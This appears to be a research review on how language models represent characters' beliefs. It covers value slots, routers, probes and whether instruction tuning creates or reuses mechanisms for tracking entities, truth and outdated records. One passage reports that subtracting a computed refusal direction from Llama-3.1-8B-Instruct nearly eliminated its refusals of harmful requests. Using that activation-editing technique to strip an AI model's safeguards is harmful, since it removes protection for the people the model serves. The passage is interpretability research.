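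The 14B results are the most reliable. Qwen2.5-14B answered both questions accurately enough in all five samples of test items, with transfer between 0.89 and 0.96. The two 7B Qwen models met that standard in only one of the five, although their transfer was also stable.

The term "slot" may suggest something more specialised than the evidence requires. The paper places the slot at the value token, the word that names the colour. Swapping the colour information there is close to replacing "blue" with "red" in the text, which should work for both beliefs and facts. The overlap with inferred beliefs is more informative because no sentence in those stories states what Carol believes.

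### A router at the question

If the slot doesn't determine whether the model answers with Anna's belief or with reality, something else must. The researchers looked at the last token of the question, where the model is about to answer.

Take a text in which Anna believes that the cup is blue but it is really red, followed by "The cup is". The models usually complete this with "red". The researchers now copy a few directions from a separate text, which could be about Ben's belief that a hat is green. The outcome shows what they copied:

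- If the model answers "green", the directions carried a colour.
- If it answers "blue", they carried an instruction to answer from the character's point of view, and the model found Anna's colour by itself.

The models gave the equivalent of "blue" in every case and never the donor's colour. The reverse swap, which copies directions from a text about reality, made the models answer questions about a belief with the real colour, also in every case. The researchers call these directions routers.

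The belief and reality routers are largely separate. Using one in place of the other recovered at most 0.20 of the effect according to the paper's tables, or 0.28 according to its text. Both are below the limit of 0.30, which the researchers set after the first Qwen runs but before testing Mistral and OLMo 2. They also report that the two subspaces are nearly perpendicular, with a largest cosine of 0.19 to 0.28. This is weaker evidence, because small random subspaces of a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too. Two random eight-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would have a largest cosine of about 0.09.

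A search for effective directions can also find ones that the model does not normally use. To check, the researchers removed each router from ordinary runs, without any donor. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy fell from 96% to 0% on belief questions and from 100% to 2% on reality questions. Removing random directions had almost no effect. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern from lower starting points (60% on belief and 77% on reality). This is the best evidence that the models use the routers when they answer.

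One control failed because copying the belief router into a question that the model already answered with the belief disrupted some of Qwen's answers, when it should have changed nothing. The researchers attribute this to donor activations that differ slightly from those the model normally produces at that point. In Mistral, the result was too close to that of random directions to be informative. With this stricter control included, Qwen2.5-7B passed in three of five repetitions.

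Sahin and colleagues report a related split in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, where some attention heads respond when a belief no longer matches reality and others retrieve the answer. When Wang and colleagues switched off heads in Pythia-1B, the effect on answers about belief also differed from the effect on answers about reality.

### A perfect probe in the wrong place

The researchers also trained a linear probe on the activations at the colour word in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict whether the word belonged to the clause about Anna's belief or the clause about reality. The probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) was 1.000 in every layer from 1 to 28. It was near chance when the labels were shuffled.

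The value slot, which controls the colour in the answer at this token, works almost equally well for both questions, so the probe result alone doesn't show that the model keeps belief and reality apart here.

The two findings are compatible because an activation can hold two pieces of information along different directions. For example, one coordinate could be +1 for blue and −1 for red, and another could be +1 for the belief clause and −1 for the reality clause.

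| Colour word | Colour coordinate | Clause coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| "blue" in Anna's belief | +1 | +1 |
| "red" in reality | −1 | −1 |
| "blue" in Anna's belief, after a swap with "red" | −1 | +1 |

After the swap, the model answers "red" when asked what Anna thinks. A probe on the clause coordinate still classifies the word as part of her belief with perfect accuracy, so the probe reads a different direction from the one the swap changes.

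The perfect score is also unsurprising, because a probe could succeed by detecting the wording of the clause. The words "believes" or "in reality" come shortly before the colour, and attention can carry them to the colour word in the first layer.

This doesn't show that the model ignores the clause information. The search looked for directions that change the colour, so it could have missed those that mark the clause. The router must somehow find Anna's colour rather than the real one, and it may rely on the mark at the colour word. Removing that mark and asking both questions again would test this, but the paper reports no such experiment. It claims only that the slot does not select between belief and reality.

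Where a belief probe is applied matters as much as its accuracy. A probe can be perfectly accurate at a token where the controlling directions don't distinguish belief from reality, and an intervention at that token can miss a separation that happens later. The score of 1.000 is not comparable with the roughly 80% that Zhu and colleagues and Bortoletto and colleagues found for the protagonist label, because that label depends on combining the statement with what the character saw, whereas here the text itself marks the clause. The researchers ran this probe on only one model.

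*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap for relations between a concept and the broader concept it falls under. These relations were linearly decodable in four models, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions often had little effect on the words the model predicted.

### What tuning changes in Qwen

Instruction tuning seems to leave the value slot unchanged. The slot in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct matches the base model's about as closely as repeated searches match each other. In both models, transfer between belief and reality is 0.92 and the router works in every case. The tuned model apparently uses mechanisms that pretraining produced, so the probe gains from tuning in Llama-2 may not be evidence of a new ability.

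One measurement does differ after tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, directions trained on inferred beliefs control stated ones well (0.89), but directions trained on stated beliefs recover less than half of the control over inferred ones (0.47). This pattern would arise if the subspace for inferred beliefs contained the shared core plus some extra directions. The researchers suggest that tuning enlarges the step that infers the belief.

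OLMo-2-7B-Instruct has no such imbalance, so instruction tuning doesn't always produce one. An imbalance may also arise without tuning. In Qwen2.5-14B, Steele and colleagues found transfer of 0.33 in one direction and 0.86 in the other for counterfactual statements, while transfer for beliefs was nearly even (0.74 and 0.79). The counterfactual imbalance was absent in Mistral-Small-24B, and they conclude that only the shared core is a stable finding. The figure of 0.47 is weak evidence about what tuning does, because the belief experiment used 72 test items per model and tested only Qwen both before and after tuning.

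### Second-order beliefs and elicitation

Tuning has a much larger effect on answers to second-order questions. Without help, base models did no better than chance at any size up to 32B and tended to give the real colour. Instruction-tuned models scored 36% at 3B and 91% at 7–8B. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 9% to 94% with tuning.

The low base score may not show a failure to understand, because the printed example doesn't mention whether Anna knows what Ben thinks. She might assume that he knows the truth too, in which case "red" would be a reasonable answer. The tuned model's high score may not show understanding either. The question repeats the words "Ben thinks the cup is" from the text, so the model could answer correctly by copying the colour that followed them.

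A second set of stories partly addresses both objections. One character puts an object somewhere and leaves, another moves it, and the model must say what the second character thinks the first believes. Here the mover has a reason to think the other is mistaken, and the text never states the belief. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 97% right, and the order of the two locations made little difference. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 88% on the cup stories to between 57% and 65%, and its answers depended heavily on which location came first. The researchers therefore treat the threshold as uncertain for models near 8B.

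To find out whether the base models lacked the ability, the researchers changed the prompt.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B base | Qwen2.5-14B base |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 9% | not above chance |
| Worked examples with answers only | 11% | 37%, depending on clause order |
| Prompt that walks through the reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt with only the two steps | 99% | 100% |

The two steps are Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it. The shorter prompt has no rule for choosing the answer, so the models were not just following one.

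A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so if a base model answers every item correctly with the right prompt, its weights already contain what it needs to answer with that help. The rise from 9% to 94% therefore doesn't, by itself, show that tuning created the ability. Tuning may instead have taught the model to take the two steps without a reminder. Ordinary worked examples failed, which suggests that the base model needed more than a demonstration of the answer format.

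However, the prompts give the model some help. A model that receives the steps in order doesn't have to work out that it should consider Ben's belief first, which may be the hard part of the task. The researchers have not tested whether a base model can combine the two beliefs without this help, and they don't establish why tuning makes so large a difference.

Interventions on second-order questions, which ask about beliefs about beliefs, gave similar results. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, directions for ordinary beliefs controlled answers to these questions with a transfer of 0.90, and the reverse transfer was 1.00, so both kinds of belief use the same value slot. Tests with worked examples in the prompt showed that the base version of Qwen2.5-14B already had a separate router for the nested belief. Each result comes from a single model and appears in an appendix as preliminary.

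## Entity tracking, truth and mismatch detection as possible sources

To classify "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk" correctly, a model has to track what the pitcher held before and after the swap (entity tracking), detect that Noor's information is out of date (mismatch detection) and check the statement against the result (truth evaluation). All three steps also apply to things other than minds. If models already learn to do them in pretraining, they could build belief representations largely from general-purpose abilities, and tuning might only improve those abilities.

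Few studies compare how base and tuned models process characters' beliefs. Most studies that compare the internals of base and tuned models use tasks without characters, and most that trace how a model handles a character's belief examine only tuned models. Steele and colleagues' work on the value slot is the main exception.

### What each view predicts

Tuning could strengthen what pretraining left in the model, or it could create something new. The two views predict different results in three tests.

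| Test | If tuning strengthens | If tuning creates |
|---|---|---|
| Find the components that do the task in the base model, then run only those in the tuned model | They do most of the work | They do little of it |
| Train a probe on the base model and apply it to the tuned model | It works about as well as a new probe | It falls towards chance |
| Copy activations from the tuned model into the base model | The base model's answers improve | They don't improve, or get worse |

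Tuning starts from the base model's weights, so much of the model will stay the same whichever view is right. Persistence after tuning is therefore informative only if a random set of components fails the same test, or if some other ability is known to change.

Negative results are ambiguous too, because tuning can move a representation to new directions without changing its function. Tuning could also connect two existing components for the first time. Each component would then pass the test, even though the ability that depends on their connection would be new.

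### Seven boxes in LLaMA-7B

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, ran the first and third tests on entity tracking. Their texts describe seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q…") and end with "Box F contains the", where the correct next word is "apple". They compared the base model LLaMA-7B with three tuned versions. Vicuna was tuned on users' conversations with a chatbot, and Goat and FLoat on arithmetic problems. Goat's training adjusted only a small set of added weights, while FLoat's adjusted all of them.

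The researchers first looked for the attention heads that LLaMA-7B uses for the task. They replaced the signal passing from one head to another with the signal produced by a scrambled text, and kept the connections where this most lowered the model's score for the correct answer. After pruning, 72 heads remained. They then ran each model with all heads outside these 72 fixed at their average outputs.

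| Model | Tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, LLaMA's 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | not tuned | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored 0% or 1%, so the models' shared origin alone doesn't explain the overlap. In Goat, the 72 heads reach 73%, better than the whole base model. The old heads, together with the feed-forward blocks, which the researchers left running, can therefore provide about 7 points of Goat's 16-point gain over LLaMA. The other 9 points need further heads.

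A separate search in Goat and FLoat found 175 heads in each, roughly including LLaMA's original 72. More than half of the heads in these larger circuits were therefore not in LLaMA's circuit, although circuit size also depends on how many heads the search is set to keep. The title's claim that tuning "enhances" existing mechanisms fits the heads' function better than it fits the set of heads involved.

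Most of the heads in the middle of the circuit carry the position of the right object in the list, not its name. A final group of heads uses that position to retrieve the word. Swapping activations between texts showed that the heads had the same functions in all four models, including the extra heads in Goat and FLoat.

For the third test, the researchers gave a tuned model and LLaMA the same text and copied the outputs of selected heads from the tuned model into LLaMA. Copying from the heads that fetch the word raised LLaMA to the tuned models' accuracy, but this shows less because those heads' outputs already contain the answer. Copying from the heads that pass on the position is a better test, since LLaMA then has to find the word itself. This also raised accuracy substantially, so LLaMA could evidently use a clearer version of a signal it already produced.

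The Vicuna row is the most relevant to instruction tuning, and it shows no gain, since the difference between 66% and 67% is well within sampling error for 500 test items. The evidence that tuning strengthens entity tracking comes from arithmetic training, while conversation training, which resembles SFT, left it about the same. Prakash and colleagues caution that they studied one task and three tuned models.

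The task is also simpler than tracking Noor's belief, because the boxes' contents never change and nobody looks at them. The result is mainly relevant to BigToM's oracle label, which was already easy to decode from base models. It doesn't directly explain the 20-point gain on the protagonist label in Llama-2-7B, since that label also depends on what Noor saw.

### From boxes to beliefs

Prakash also led *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, which traces how models answer questions about characters. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model should answer "unknown" when asked what Bob believes the cup contains, unless the story says that Bob can observe Carla's actions.

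In the proposed mechanism, the model labels each character, object and drink by its order of appearance, such as "first character" or "second drink". It stores the labels for Bob and the bottle at the word "beer", where they serve as an address. When a question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model copies the same labels to the end of the prompt, where they serve as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the label "first drink". A second lookback uses that label to retrieve the word "beer".

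The best evidence for the labels comes from an intervention on the model's activations. Suppose a story mentions beer and then coffee, and the model is about to answer "coffee". The researchers replace its activation at the last token with one from a different story, where the right answer is "tea" and tea is the first drink. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, doing this after layer 56 makes the model answer "tea". Doing it anywhere between layers 34 and 52 makes it answer "beer", the first drink in the original story. At those layers the activation must carry something like "the first drink" rather than the word itself, much like the position signal that LLaMA-7B uses for boxes.

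A third lookback handles what one character can see. The sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions" produces a marker that later tokens use to retrieve information about Carla. That information appears to be her order label, but the researchers could not confirm this with only two characters. This lookback is the step closest to what separates the protagonist label from the oracle label.

All three models that the study examined internally are tuned: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The researchers chose them because they answered more than 80% of questions correctly both with and without sentences about who can observe whom. The study therefore can't show whether lookbacks exist before tuning. It also doesn't test the effect of size, despite including models of different sizes, because the researchers excluded weaker models at the start.

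The paper's appendix does report answers from four base models and their tuned versions.

| Model | No visibility sentences, base → tuned | Visibility sentences, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.0% → 94.8% | 6.1% → 71.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.7% → 34.9% | 11.7% → 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.6% → 72.2% | 29.3% → 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.5% → 96.2% | 43.3% → 91.2% |

The Qwen models gain a lot from tuning and Llama-3-8B gains almost nothing, so tuning by itself doesn't produce the ability. The base models may have the ability and still score low, because the prompt opens with six numbered rules, including when to answer "unknown", and base models haven't been trained to follow such rules.

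Qwen2.5-14B would be the best model for a direct comparison. Its base version gets 86.5% right without visibility sentences, so it must have some way of linking characters, objects and drinks, and researchers could repeat the same interventions on it. It also has the shared value slot, so at least the last step, fetching the word, plausibly comes from pretraining. It is less clear whether the visibility step does too, because the base version gets only 43.3% right with visibility sentences.

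Preliminary experiments suggest that Llama-3-70B-Instruct uses the same kind of lookback for BigToM's questions about Noor's milk as for the stories about Bob and Carla, but the directions that hold the order labels differ significantly between the two datasets. If one model can use different directions for the same procedure on two datasets, a base model and its chat version could do so on the same dataset. A belief probe that failed to transfer between them would therefore be weak evidence that tuning had created a new mechanism.

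### Truth probes before and after tuning

Du ran the probe test for factual truth, using statements such as "The city of Kozhikode is in India". The probe is simpler than logistic regression. Its direction is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones:

t = mean(h | true) − mean(h | false)

The probe then estimates the probability that a new statement is true as σ(h · t), where h is the statement's activation. Each probe was trained on five sets of statements and tested on a sixth. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version.

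| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on Instruct model | Base probe on Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish words | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animals | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Scientific facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

On the tuned model, the base model's probe is at most 2.3 points worse than the tuned model's own probe, and it is better on three of the six sets. The results are similar for a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained only with SFT and for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The comparison leaves out an SFT version of Mistral because it performed no better than chance on these statements.

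In the row for cities, the same probe rises from 81.1% on the base model to 95.9% on the tuned one without retraining. This could reflect strengthening, but a simpler possibility is that tuning shifted all the activations to a better position relative to a fixed boundary. The probe's formula has no constant, so such a shift could affect the result unless the activations were centred first.

Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also steers a tuned model's answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as well as the tuned model's own direction does. For the cities, it achieves 90% of the largest possible change in the Instruct model, compared with 88% for that model's own direction.

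For comparison, Du computed a refusal direction in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests, and counted how often replies opened with words such as "I can't".

| Change to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Refusals before | With its own direction | With the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the direction, harmful requests | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Add the direction, harmless requests | 0% | 100% | 8% |

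The test can therefore fail between a base model and its tuned version, so the fact that the two models share most of their weights doesn't by itself explain why the truth direction passed. Developers explicitly train models to refuse. The missing belief-probe comparison would show whether belief tracking behaves more like truth or more like refusal.

Comparing these models can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training, because the SFT and Instruct versions are separate branches from the same base model, not successive stages of one process. The SFT version was tuned on Tülu 3, a public collection of instruction data, while the Instruct version comes from Meta's own training.

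In another experiment, copying activations from the base model into the tuned one almost always carried over the information that made a factual statement true, but copying in the other direction often failed. Du concludes that old representations of knowledge keep working after tuning while new ones develop beside them. In the experiments with boxes, however, activations from tuned models did work in the base model, so the results of the third test may depend on the ability being tested.

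Findings about truth directions may extend to characters' beliefs, since a belief probe on statements that begin "Noor believes" might be reading a general truth direction. Applying a probe trained on statements about cities and inventors to statements about Noor could test this. But the model recalls a fact about Kozhikode from its weights, and nothing in the prompt can change that fact, whereas it has to work out what Noor believes from what she saw. A stable truth direction would not explain how the model works this out, and most of the gain from tuning may come from improvements in that step.

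### Outdated beliefs, photographs and copies

The work of Sahin and colleagues bears on the step that depends on what Noor saw. They asked whether models have machinery for beliefs in particular or for any record that has gone out of date. They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct three kinds of task:

- **Belief:** Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
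- **Photograph:** Someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue before Bob moves it. Where does the photograph show it?
- **Code:** A Python program copies a list and then changes an entry in the original. What does the copy contain?

Each task has a matching version where the record stays up to date. Alice sees the move, the photographer takes the picture afterwards, or the program gives the list a second name instead of copying it, so the change shows up under both names.

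Psychologists have used the photograph task with children because it has the structure of a false-belief story but involves no mind. In people, the right temporoparietal junction, a region involved in thinking about others, responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs.

The researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time from one prompt into another and measured how much this changed the model's preference between the two answers. Some pairs of prompts differed only in whether the record was outdated, others only in the correct answer, and others in both. This gave 1,920 effects for each kind of pair, one per head.

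Heads that respond to an outdated record are mainly in layers 29 to 35, and heads that respond to the answer are mainly in layers 36 to 46. The two lists are only weakly correlated (0.21), but their sum almost perfectly predicts the effects when the record's status and the answer both change (0.98). The model seems to first select the old or the current value, then retrieve it.

The heads for outdated records are largely the same in the belief, photograph and code tasks. The lists of heads correlate at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.87 between beliefs and code. A mechanism that recognised only the plot of the Sally-Anne test would probably not show up in Python programs.

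A stronger test is to take the direction that marks an outdated record in one task and add it to the same heads in another task. The researchers chose 22 heads for their effect on beliefs. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of the task's own directions, after subtracting the effect of random directions.

| Tested on | Belief directions | Photograph directions | Code directions |
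|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

Directions from photographs change answers about Alice slightly more than directions from stories about beliefs do. Transfer to the other two tasks is much weaker. If the heads carried only one common signal, every entry would be near 100%. Part of the shortfall may come from the method, since the researchers fitted and tested each task's own directions on the same prompts, but 23% is low enough that the heads may well carry task-specific signals too.

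In the stories, the outdated place is always mentioned first, so the heads might only signal "take the first place mentioned". The researchers varied the order in the code task but not in the stories. In the code task, the heads' outputs grouped by copy or second name, not by position.

They also looked at how the signal reaches the answer. Subtracting the average difference between false-belief and true-belief stories just before the final heads made those heads attend more to the truck's current location than to the old one. Yet accuracy on these false-belief stories fell only from 96.9% to 94.2%, about the same as after a random change of the same size (94.7%). Adding the difference to true-belief stories had a larger effect, cutting accuracy from 92.9% to 64.4%, compared with 85.8% for a random change. The answer evidently depends only partly on where these heads attend.

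Sahin and colleagues suggest that a signal marking a record as outdated determines whether the model looks up the stored value or the current one, and that a lookback then retrieves the right word. They add that there is no evidence yet that this signal is the same direction as the one that separates true from false statements.

The study included no base model. Its second model, Gemma-2-27B-it, is also tuned, and it showed the same two groups of heads for beliefs and an overlap between beliefs and photographs. The researchers state that their design doesn't address whether the heads emerge in pretraining or whether post-training sharpens them. An origin in pretraining is plausible because Python code is common in pretraining text, and a model that predicts programs well has to distinguish a copy of an object from a second name for it. Repeating the head-by-head test on the base version of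 Qwen2.5-14B would answer the question for that model.

The researchers conclude that general mechanisms contribute to success on the classic test, but they leave open "additional belief-specific computations". They looked for what the tasks share, which doesn't rule out other circuits that respond only to minds. Their stories came from three templates with a single change in each, so a model could also be following an abstract template. They did not test second-order beliefs, desires or intentions.

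### Shared units for theory of mind and pragmatics

Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for overlap between theory of mind and pragmatic skills, such as understanding irony and hints. Unlike the work on lookbacks and outdated records, their study includes base models. Across 48 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the accuracy of answers in the two areas correlated at 0.68. Larger and tuned models did better in both.

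They then borrowed a method from brain imaging. In 20 models, they compared activations on texts that call for reasoning about mental states with activations on similar texts that don't, such as a story about an out-of-date bus schedule. They zeroed the units whose activations differed most (at most 1% of each model) and tested the model again. As a control, they zeroed the same number of units whose activations hardly differed.

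In the study's regression, switching off the theory-of-mind units lowered accuracy, with coefficients of 0.25 for theory of mind and 0.30 for pragmatics. These effects were only 0.06 and 0.07 larger than those of switching off the control units. If the coefficients are on the usual log-odds scale, a model with 70% accuracy on theory of mind would lose about 5 percentage points, of which only about 1 is specific to the chosen units. The damage to pragmatics was not reliably greater than the damage to grammar and simple inference. The researchers call their evidence for shared mechanisms "suggestive", which seems right.

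The effect did not differ reliably by size. For theory of mind, the estimated difference between large models (over 32 billion parameters) and medium ones was 0.15, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.42. Between medium and small models (up to 8 billion), it was −0.04, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.18. Both intervals include differences as large as the whole effect of 0.25, so the machinery may not be equally shared at every size.

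In a further test on 13 models, switching off the same units also hurt performance on a version of the entity tracking task with boxes. For most ways of choosing the units, entity tracking declined the most, while analogies declined less. Units identified using false-belief stories therefore seem to contribute a lot to tracking which objects are where. This fits the idea that belief tracking builds on entity tracking, although switching off 1% of a network is too crude to show how the two connect.

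The study covers ten base models and ten tuned ones, mostly direct counterparts, so it already has what it needs to compare them. Its regressions account for tuned models being more accurate in general, but not for the ablation affecting them differently. A first test of whether tuning reuses the chosen units would be to count how many each base model shares with its tuned version.
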